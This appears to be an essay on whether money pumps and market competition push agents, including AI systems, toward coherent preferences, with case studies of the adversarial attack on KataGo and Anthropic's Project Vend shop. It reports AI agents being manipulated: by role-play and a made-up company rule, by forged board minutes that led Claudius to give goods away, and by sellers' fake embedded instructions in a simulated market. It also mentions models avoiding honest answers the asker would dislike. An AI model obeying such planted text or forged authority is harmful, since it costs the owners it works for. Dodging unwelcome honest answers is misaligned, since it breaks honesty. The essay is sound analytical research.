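A trade at market prices exchanges things of equal value. If prices don't change between trades, Naif's final holdings are worth as much as the initial ones. Holdings with less on every day would be worth less, so no series of such trades can leave Naif with them.

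This protection depends on Naif taking the best offer available. An agent that accepts the first offer it likes, or can deal with only one trading partner, is in the same position as Naif facing a monopolist.

The theorem doesn't cover the coffee drinker, because their preferences form a cycle even at a single moment, but competition should help them too. If swapping cups costs the sellers nothing, they will undercut each other until the swaps are free, and the drinker can go round the cycle without paying.

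Laibson describes two money-pump arguments that economists use to dismiss odd preferences. One is that people with such preferences will go bankrupt and stop mattering. The other is that we rarely see anybody running a money pump, so few people can have preferences that make one possible. Neither argument works for Naif in a competitive market, because Naif keeps the £6 and has no reason to change. The forecast about AI has the same problem, because competition between exploiters removes the losses that were supposed to make an agent coherent.

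### Losses that competition leaves in place

Competition doesn't protect Naif from the cost of trading. An earlier version of the paper, by Yariv and Laibson (2004), concludes that when trading has a cost, a Dutch book is plausible only if agents are wrong about their own future behaviour. Suppose each of Naif's trades costs 5p in fees. Naif pays on Monday to even out the later days and pays again on Tuesday to undo it, ending with about £2.98, £1.95 and 98p, which is 10p less in total and less on every day. Someone with the same preferences who foresaw Tuesday's change of mind would not pay for a trade they were going to reverse, so they would be safe even from the monopolist.

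So trading costs, which protect an agent when they fall on the exploiter, can also drain an agent that keeps changing its mind.

The theorem also doesn't rule out trades that leave Naif worse off by every day's standards. Suppose Naif starts with £2.50, £2 and £1.50 to spend on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. At even prices, Monday's trade changes these amounts to £3, £1.50 and £1.50, and Tuesday's changes them to £3, £2 and £1. This isn't a Dutch book, because Naif spends 50p more on Monday. But Monday's formula gives 1.445 for the final amounts and 1.466 for the original ones, so Naif is worse off by Monday's standards. The same is true by Tuesday's and Wednesday's.

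A consumer who foresees on Monday what they will do on Tuesday still ends up with the same amounts, because they have no way to stop themselves. A binding contract could solve the problem, but only if it allowed for unexpected events and nobody was willing to help the consumer out of it later.

Competition may also fail to teach customers about their mistakes. Laibson describes a model he developed with Gabaix in which banks attract customers with cheap accounts and make their money from fees that some customers overlook. Suppose an account costs £100 a year to run, and half the customers pay £90 in fees they didn't expect. Competition pushes the advertised price down to £55. Customers who overlook the fees pay £145, while those who know about them pay £55 and avoid the fees with effort they value at £10. A bank without such fees would have to charge £100. If it explains its rival's fees,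 the customers it educates will stay with the rival and avoid them, because the rival's account then costs them only £65, including the effort.

Sellers on eBay face plenty of competition, yet they have profited from bidders who don't fully allow for shipping charges. In 80 auctions run by Hossain and Morgan, raising the shipping charge from nothing to $3.99 increased the seller's total revenue, including shipping, from $7.54 to $10.14. Bidders reduced their bids by only $1.39 instead of the full $3.99. They may have had coherent preferences and just overlooked a cost.

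Adding more competitors may not help much either. If buyers' errors in judging products follow a bell curve, Laibson calculates that going from 10 firms to 1,000 cuts the markup over cost by only about half.

In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study buyers who make a different mistake. These buyers look at one person who already bought a lottery ticket, and buy one themselves if that person did well. If a £2 ticket pays £3 half the time, it loses 50p on average, but half of these buyers will see a winner and buy. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit these buyers over time through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Presumably, seeing someone resell the asset at a profit encourages others to buy it.

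Some of these buyers will make money, so this is a looser kind of money pump than the ones in the coffee example. It also doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv, because their consumers can be wrong about their own future choices, whereas Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about what they are buying.

### Friedman's argument and a bet on a fair coin

Naif keeps the £6 when exploiters compete, but could still fall behind people who invest better. Market selection is the claim that traders with wrong beliefs lose their wealth to better-informed traders, and with it their influence on the market.

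The idea that competition removes irrational actors was first applied to firms. Critics had pointed out that managers don't have the information to maximize profits. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that a firm which happens to act like a profit maximizer "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008). Other firms, he argued, lose resources and survive only on money from outside. Economists can then treat firms as if they maximized profits, even if no manager does the calculation. The forecast that AI will act as if it maximized expected utility relies on similar reasoning. In 1964, Cootner extended the argument to traders, saying that those who forecast better grow richer, so their forecasts influence prices more.

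We can calculate how fast this happens in a simple case. Two traders start with £100 each and bet on a fair coin in every round. One correctly thinks the chance of heads is 50%, and the other thinks it is 60%. They buy some tickets that pay £1 on heads and some that pay £1 on tails. Both have logarithmic utility, so they divide their money between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to their beliefs. They are also equally patient, so they spend the same share of their wealth on living costs, and we can ignore that spending.

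The price of a heads ticket is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. In the first round this is 55p, and a tails ticket costs 45p.

| | Spent on heads | Spent on tails | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 50% | £50 | £50 | £90.91 | £111.11 |
| Believes 60% | £60 | £40 | £109.09 | £88.89 |

Heads multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth, relative to the other's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, so the mistaken trader typically loses about 4% every two rounds. For a trader who puts the chance of heads at p, the typical time for relative wealth to halve is:

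rounds to halve = ln 2 ÷ {½ × ln[0.25 / (p × (1 − p))]}

This gives about 34 rounds if p is 0.60 but nearly 3,500 if p is 0.51, so an error one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to punish.

After 34 rounds, the trader who wrongly believes 60% is still ahead, by luck, about 30% of the time. As this trader's share of the wealth shrinks, the price of a heads ticket moves from 55p towards the correct 50p. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shifts between traders by the same formula a Bayesian would use to shift probability between competing theories.

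The theory gives time in rounds of betting, so the calendar time depends on how often the traders bet. The trader who believes 51% would take 289 years to lose half their relative wealth at one bet a month, but 58 minutes at one bet a second. If AI systems make many independent bets quickly, selection could remove errors among them that would last for generations among human investors.

### When mistaken traders survive

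Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley found much more general conditions under which the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive and the others' consumption shrinks to nothing, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. Traders must be equally patient and able to bet on every possible outcome, and the total amount available to consume must stay within fixed limits. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth survives, and prices stay wrong.

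If patience differs, the survivor is the trader with the highest survival index:

survival index = ln(patience) − error in beliefs

Patience here is the weight a trader gives the next round relative to this one, which for a trader with logarithmic utility is also the share of wealth saved each round. The error is the denominator of the halving formula, about 0.0204 for the trader who believes 60%. If the accurate trader saves 95% of their wealth each round, the trader who believes 60% can match their index by saving 97%, and the trader who believes 51% needs to save only 95.02%. Wealth may therefore go to whoever saves most, even if someone else has better beliefs.

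The requirement that people can bet on everything also matters. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders can buy only one asset. It doubles their money each period, but one trader believes it triples their money. This optimist saves more as a result, and the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 17% after four periods and 2.5% after nine. The accurate trader has no way to bet against the mistake, like the investors who knew that Palm was overpriced but couldn't find shares to borrow.

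De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann made the best-known case that noise traders can survive in papers published in 1990 and 1991. According to Blume and Easley, the 1990 paper showed that noise traders can earn higher average returns than rational traders because they take more risk. But it assumed a fixed population of noise traders, so it couldn't show whether they would survive. In the 1991 paper, overconfident traders underestimate the risk of particular assets. Most of them eventually lose out, but a few get so lucky that the group's share of total wealth rises.

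The coin bet helps explain the dispute. Relative wealth rises or falls by 20% with equal probability each round, so its average stays the same even though its typical value halves every 34 rounds. If a huge number of mistaken traders each bet on a separate coin, a few very lucky ones would keep the average up while almost all the others lost relative wealth.

Blume and Easley object that noise traders can survive as a group forever only if there are infinitely many of them. In any fixed group, even the lucky traders eventually decline, so the group's share of wealth goes to zero. They are right about the long run, and they add that infinities don't exist in real economies. But real economies don't have infinite time either, and a large group of noise traders could last a long time before its lucky members declined.

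Selection may be too slow to matter even under favourable conditions. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who are wrong about how fast the economy will grow. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually disappear, but in Yan's calibrations this process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are always badly wrong can come to dominate the market.

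This differs from the earlier result partly because Yan's economy can grow without limit. In a growing economy, traders' utility functions affect how much they save for a richer future, and therefore who survives. Blume and Easley warn against attributing this to attitudes to risk, because it would happen even if the future were certain.

Prices don't necessarily become correct as mistaken traders lose their wealth, either. *Market selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2017) gives separate conditions for traders to survive and to affect prices in the long run. In the coin model, a fairly small group can have a large effect on prices for a while. Suppose the true chance of a crash is 0.1%, but traders with a tenth of all wealth think it is 2%. A ticket that pays £1 in a crash will then cost 0.29p, almost three times what it should.

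### Wrong beliefs and incoherent preferences

The trader who believes a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent. Their probabilities add up to 100%, so nobody can sell them a Dutch book. They lose money because their beliefs are inaccurate. All the traders in Blume and Easley's main results maximize expected utility by their own beliefs, so those results show which maximizers survive, but can't show that selection favours maximizers over other agents.

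Blume and Easley also prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones fits some coherent set of beliefs. A trader who becomes more confident of heads after every tail can therefore satisfy all the axioms and still go broke.

An incoherent agent that keeps making wasteful choices will control a shrinking share of resources, and that share will shrink faster if its mistakes are more expensive or more frequent. But the loss may be tiny. If the coffee drinker has £1,000 and somebody runs the money pump once per round, the coffee drinker loses 3p a round. A coherent trader with £1,000 who puts the probability at 60% typically falls behind by about £20 in the first round, and one who puts it at 51% falls behind by about 20p. Selection would remove both coherent traders before the coffee drinker, assuming the coffee drinker bets at the right odds and saves as much as everyone else.

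Probabilities that don't add up to 100% can cost much more. The Dutch book victim whose probabilities for heads and tails add up to 130% loses 30p on each pair of tickets if a seller can charge them what they think the tickets are worth. But if sellers compete, the pair will cost £1 and the buyer will lose nothing on it. The buyer may still divide their money badly between heads and tails, which would hurt them in the same way as it would hurt someone whose probabilities add up to 100% but are wrong.

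Market selection gives some support to the idea that wasteful AI systems will lose ground, but much less to the idea that the survivors will satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It favors agents that save and bet accurately. An agent can do both while being incoherent about something else, and many coherent agents would save too little or bet inaccurately.

### Company boards that vote in circles

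Friedman's argument has problems even for firms. According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner (1999) modelled firms that maximize the expected value of their future dividends, with later dividends counting for less. These firms are practically certain to fail eventually, presumably because paying dividends uses up cash they could have kept for bad years. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, after a long time almost none of the survivors will be maximizing profits.

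Many successful firms also have boards whose majority votes, as Bales points out, can produce preference cycles. Suppose three directors have to choose between building a factory, taking over a rival and paying a dividend. Each has a consistent ranking:

| Director | Favourite | Second | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Dividend | Factory | Takeover |
| Bob | Factory | Takeover | Dividend |
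| Carol | Takeover | Dividend | Factory |

Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose the factory over the takeover. Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose the takeover over the dividend. Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose the dividend over the factory. The board therefore has a preference cycle, although none of its members does.

In principle, an adviser who charged £100,000 for each change of plan could lead the board through all three and back to where it started, £300,000 poorer. A more realistic exploiter is a chair who sets the order of votes. If the board first votes between the factory and the takeover, the factory wins, but the dividend then beats it. If the board first votes between the takeover and the dividend, the takeover wins, but the factory then beats it. The chair can get any of the three options by saving it for the last vote.

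Bales doesn't estimate how often real boards have such cycles. The cycles would be hard to count, since a board that votes on only one or two pairs of options leaves no record of one. Three directors can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, 12 of which produce a cycle. If all rankings were equally likely and each director's was independent of the others', the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18.

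The true rate could easily be lower, because directors usually agree on a lot. Suppose the options are a small, a medium and a large budget, and each director likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite. Then a cycle is impossible, because the favourite of the director in the middle never loses a vote. But cycles become more likely when directors compare many options in several ways.

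Bales suggests that firms keep majority voting because its incoherence does little harm in practice, or because its benefits outweigh the harm. This is plausible, but the survival of voting is weak evidence for it. Competition can remove a procedure only if some rivals use a better one, and most large companies have boards that vote. Companies with a single controlling owner haven't driven out the rest, but they differ from other companies in many ways besides how they make decisions.

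Voting likely lets directors correct each other's mistakes. Suppose each of three directors independently makes the right choice between two options 70% of the time. The majority will be right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases. If the board let one director with a consistent ranking decide everything, its choices would never cycle, but it would choose wrongly 30% of the time instead of about 22%.

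## AI systems that opponents did exploit: Go programs and shopkeeping agents

An adviser would have to know every director's ranking and get three decisions reversed in a row to take £300,000 from a board whose votes form a cycle. Some AI systems are much easier to exploit, because an opponent can practise against them for months or talk to them all day.

To tell whether a system's preferences caused its loss, we can ask whether it would have refused the bad deal if it had understood the facts. If so, the problem was its knowledge or skill, and making its preferences coherent wouldn't have helped. The coffee drinker, by contrast, knows what is in each cup and still makes all three swaps.

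### An opponent trained to beat one program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations of the game. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

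KataGo comes about as close to expected-utility maximization as real software does. Roughly, it values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and looks for the move most likely to win. If coherent preferences were enough to prevent exploitation, KataGo should have been very hard to exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program just to beat it:

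1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which doesn't learn from the games.
2. The attacker trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo, or one that searches further.

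This requires a copy of KataGo that the attacker can run on any position, but not access to the numbers inside its network.

Training the first attacker took 20 days of computing on one graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

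They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

The second attacker took 2,223 chip-days to train, about 14% of what KataGo's training took. At an illustrative price of $1 per chip-hour, that training would cost about $53,000. If someone were willing to bet $10 a game on KataGo, whoever ran the attacker would win about $9.46 a game on average and need about 5,600 games to recover the cost.

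Copying the attack is far easier than finding it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019.

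The ring of stones is unrelated to a preference cycle, because KataGo prefers winning to losing throughout. The results also form a cycle, since the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. As in rock-paper-scissors, that cycle describes how three players fare against each other, not what KataGo prefers.

KataGo loses because it misjudges the position. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Suppose KataGo bought tickets on itself at 99p each that each paid £1 if it won. Over 100 games at 4,096 visits, it would spend £99 and get back about £3. KataGo is like the trader who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads, but its error is much larger. The bets aren't a Dutch book, because KataGo occasionally wins.

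### Repairs that stopped the last attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 chip-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the trap.

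In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair. They took later versions of KataGo that had practised more of these positions. They put another copy through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it. They also built a new program on a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in case KataGo's image-recognition design was causing the problem. They then trained a new attacker against each one. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

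| Repaired program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, cheaper attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, cheaper attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
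| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, costlier attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, which lets the attacker rescue a group that should have been dead. The other attacks all use a version of the ring. Humans see these versions as almost the same and find them about equally easy to avoid, but a program that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next.

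The repairs did increase the computing needed for a successful attack, at least when KataGo also searched more. One attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing as the program it faced, and it won only 4% of games once that program searched 4,096 positions. The other attacker used 26% as much computing as its opponent. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take a prohibitive amount of computing.

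Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Unlike the coffee drinker's £50 repair, each repair to KataGo worked only against attacks that somebody had already found, so a developer who wanted to stay ahead would also have to keep spending computing on finding new ones. None of these repairs changed KataGo's preferences, since its goal throughout was to win.

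In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers into the older design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, cutting the old attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they tested this on 24 recorded games, and earlier repairs had also worked well against the old attacker, so the result doesn't settle whether a new attacker could beat the improved program.

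KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, says the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is encouraging, but ordinary playing strength has been a poor guide to this weakness. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match that year in which the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the contest roughly equal. Yet the expert who had learned the ring trap a few years earlier could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

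### A shop in an office fridge

KataGo has one goal and exact rules. A language model that runs a shop has to weigh profit against keeping customers happy, which leaves more room for inconsistent preferences.

In early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Most customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

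The shop lost money, and according to Anthropic the steepest fall came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost without doing any research. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. These are mostly failures of skill and information. An agent with coherent preferences would still need to look up what the cubes cost to price them at a profit.

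Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The company also showed Claudius what each item had cost, gave it better tools for comparing suppliers, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

Anthropic lists the fixed procedures among the changes that helped most, which is plausible because they directly address the cause of the losses on cubes. But the company made many changes at once, and the employees were also getting tired of haggling, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

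The newer models still made naive deals. An employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January. The agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose and the customer paying it if the price fell. Each 10-cent rise would have cost the shop $40. Someone who knew more about onions than the shop did could have made money on average, though the shop wasn't guaranteed to lose. The agents cancelled the deal when another employee told them that American law bans onion futures.

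Staff also tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than the market price. Selling gold too cheaply could be worse than selling snacks too cheaply, because customers could resell the gold and so profit from buying as much as the shop would sell, rather than only what they could use themselves.

### Discounts that came back

Claudius's discounts are the closest thing in these trials to inconsistent preferences. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The employee had told it who its customers were, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation here than for the cubes.

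A shop like this could become a money pump. Suppose it sells a cube for $75 to anyone who asks for a discount, and refunds the full $100 list price to anyone who complains. A customer could buy the cube, return it and make $25 each time. If the shop valued money and knew what the customer had paid, its choices would cost it $25 a round for nothing.

Anthropic doesn't describe anyone trying this, and its employees had little reason to, because they could ask for a free cube. This fits Bales's argument that exploiters usually have easier methods than money pumps. But nobody in these trials seems to have looked for preference cycles, as researchers do in survey tests of language models, so we can't conclude that Claudius had none.

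Claudius may not have been losing by its own standards. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it behave more like a friend than a business. If an agent's preferences include pleasing whoever it is talking to as well as making a profit, giving away a cube may satisfy some of them. The shop's owner still loses money, but an agent with perfectly coherent preferences could cause the same loss if those preferences weren't the ones its owner intended.

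Anthropic tried to impose discipline by adding a second agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so much of the generosity had just moved from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

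Better instructions eventually did more to stop unwise discounts. They may have made Claudius's pricing more consistent, or they may only have ruled out one kind of giveaway. To tell which, we would have to see whether refunds, credits and free samples also fell when nobody had specifically forbidden them.

### Forged board papers

Anthropic's employees had some loyalty to the project, but in November 2025 the company also let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try the shop. According to *Slashdot*'s "Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine", Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. Joanna Stern's account of the trial, republished by the Greek newspaper *To Vima*, describes what happened next.

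The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, an older model. It was strict while only a few people could talk to it, but became less strict once almost 70 journalists joined in. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then declared a day of free goods. Another reporter cited a company rule that didn't exist, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away.

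By then, the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, or about $15 per journalist. The final loss may have been smaller, since the newspaper returned the PlayStation. For someone who wanted only the money, hours of arguing with a vending machine would have been a poor use of time. But the journalists also got a story and enjoyed themselves. The earlier calculation of when exploitation is profitable counted only money, so it would miss people who will attack even when the money isn't worth their time. One person's effort can also benefit everyone else, because once the prices fall to zero, all 70 people can take what they want.

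The second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash as its supervisor, at first refused to lower prices. The same reporter then produced two forged documents. One stated that the business existed partly to bring fun to the newsroom, and the other was a set of minutes recording that its board had suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Cash eventually accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

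This loss came from false information. If the papers had been real, obeying them might well have been right, and an agent with perfectly coherent preferences that believed them would also have obeyed. The obvious fix is to have someone check such documents with the real owners. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may also have lost track of its instructions as the conversations accumulated. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the company's public models.

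Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that within about a year the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés. The article also quotes the verdict that the office machine was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". This suggests real progress in ordinary business, but it is weaker evidence that the agents have become hard to exploit, because Anthropic had already noticed its employees making fewer attempts to trick Claudius, perhaps as the novelty wore off.

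### Buying from the first seller to reply

Claudius mostly lost money as a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents as buyers in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses such as restaurants. A typical customer wanted particular dishes from a restaurant with features such as outdoor seating. The buying agent had to search for suitable businesses, ask them questions, and pay for one of their offers.

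The researchers measured each purchase by a simple formula:

customer's gain = value of the order, if it meets every requirement − price paid

They set the value at twice the average price of the items. A meal that costs $20 on average is therefore worth $40 to the customer, who gains $16 by paying $24 for it. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $24.

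Some businesses lied in their descriptions by inventing awards or reviews, spreading scares about competitors, or including text that imitated instructions to the buying agent. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used the fake instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the lies, so on this measure using a better model was an effective fix.

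Yet Sonnet 4.5 also accepted the forged board papers. One likely reason, besides the long conversations and missing safeguards, is that the simulated businesses wrote their lies in advance, whereas the reporter could see what had failed and try something else. KataGo's repairs likewise worked well against a fixed attacker but much less well against one that could adapt.

Sonnet 4.5 was no better than the others at comparing offers. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. The models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first offer every time.

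Accepting the first offer costs nothing extra if all the offers are identical, but it can be expensive when they differ. Suppose the first restaurant to reply charges $24 for the $20 meal, and the third would have charged $17. An agent that pays at once costs the customer an extra $7. It can make this mistake without preferring the more expensive meal, because it may never see the cheaper offer.

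When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to do very little reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that an agent can lose money in a crowded market even when no one deceives it.

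Taking the first acceptable offer also removes much of the protection that competition gave Naif, because a seller can then gain more by replying a second sooner than by charging less. A rule requiring the agent to wait for three offers would save the customer $7 on the meal without changing the agent's preferences.

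## How consistent language models' preferences and actions are

Researchers have tested how consistent language models like the ones behind Claudius are by giving them hundreds of thousands of forced choices between two options. Some studies find that the most capable models almost never choose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, while others find that even capable models often contradict themselves.

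### Cycles among fixed options

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, accepting only A or B as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because the order may affect the answer. They then calculated how often each model chose one outcome over the other. For example, a model might choose the parrot over a kayak 80% of the time.

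Researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and checked whether each model's preferences formed a cycle. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would have a cycle in 25% of sets. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest.

Some of this fall may reflect decisiveness and not better-ordered preferences. Suppose a model ranks a parrot above a kayak and a kayak above a mug, but each answer follows this ranking only 90% of the time. If we draw one answer for each pair, the chance of a cycle is:

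0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

If each answer follows the same ranking 99% of the time, the chance is about 1%. Larger models were more decisive.

At a rate of 1%, a set of 500 outcomes still contains about 207,000 three-outcome cycles, because there are 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500. An exploiter who tested random sets of three would find the first cycle after about 100 sets, or 300 comparisons, which costs almost nothing with a language model. Trading on the cycle is harder, because some outcomes, such as the legal right to own property or a pet parrot, can't be delivered to a chatbot.

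*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic choices. The team, which is not the Wang and colleagues who attacked KataGo, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models tended to pick shorter jobs when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

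More capable models had fewer cycles here too. When the tasks were questions like those on Quora, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its cycle rate was −0.67, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in cycle rate. But some of the weaker models had a strong position bias, meaning they favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which could be due to chance. For professional tasks, the correlation among the other 13 models was only −0.25.

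Position bias can create cycles even in a model that has no preferences among the tasks. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of each pair, so a model that always chose the first option would in effect choose between the tasks at random, and a quarter of its sets would be cycles. They prefer the results that include the biased models, because choices caused by position bias are still inconsistent.

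This is the right approach for assessing exploitation, since the exploiter decides which option to list first. Someone could charge a model with a strong enough position bias a penny to swap X for Y, then another penny to swap Y for X, without needing a third option. But the results without the biased models are more relevant to the forecast that capable AI will have well-ordered preferences. They suggest that part of the apparent improvement is just that better models respond more to what the options are.

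Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found few cycles when 12 models chose between investments described by their expected return and how much that return varies. They looked at sets of three investments where the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether the third choice was consistent with it, in this case A over C. Random choices would be consistent half the time. The models' rates ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four models, including GPT-4o.

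### Gambles, free choices and waiting

An expected-utility maximizer must have preferences without cycles and must also value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models on the second condition and found that larger models came closer to meeting it. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time, so the rankings predict free choices, but not very reliably.

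Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums paid one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Across models, this curve fitted better the larger the model was, while the exponential curve of standard economic theory fitted worse.

Suppose a model values a sum at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay). It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 in a month, because it values the $1,080 at only $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because it values them at $470 and $455. After 12 months, it will want to switch to the $1,000. This is the same change of mind that made Naif exploitable by a monopolist, and a test for cycles at a single moment would miss it. Mazeika and colleagues used hypothetical money and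 didn't wait to see whether any model changed its mind.

### Better versions of the same option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy. They argue that a harder test of a model's values is whether those values carry over to new options. They had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues, turning each outcome into a seven-step ladder. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one.

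They then compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a decent generator to a parrot, and an excellent generator to a decent one, it should prefer the excellent generator to the parrot. If it prefers the parrot, it has a preference cycle, and someone who could supply all three could run a money pump.

Each ladder and comparison statement gives a curve showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement at each of the seven steps. The main score is the percentage of curves that never fall from one step to the next. Six models ran both with and without reasoning, meaning that in one version they could work through the question before answering:

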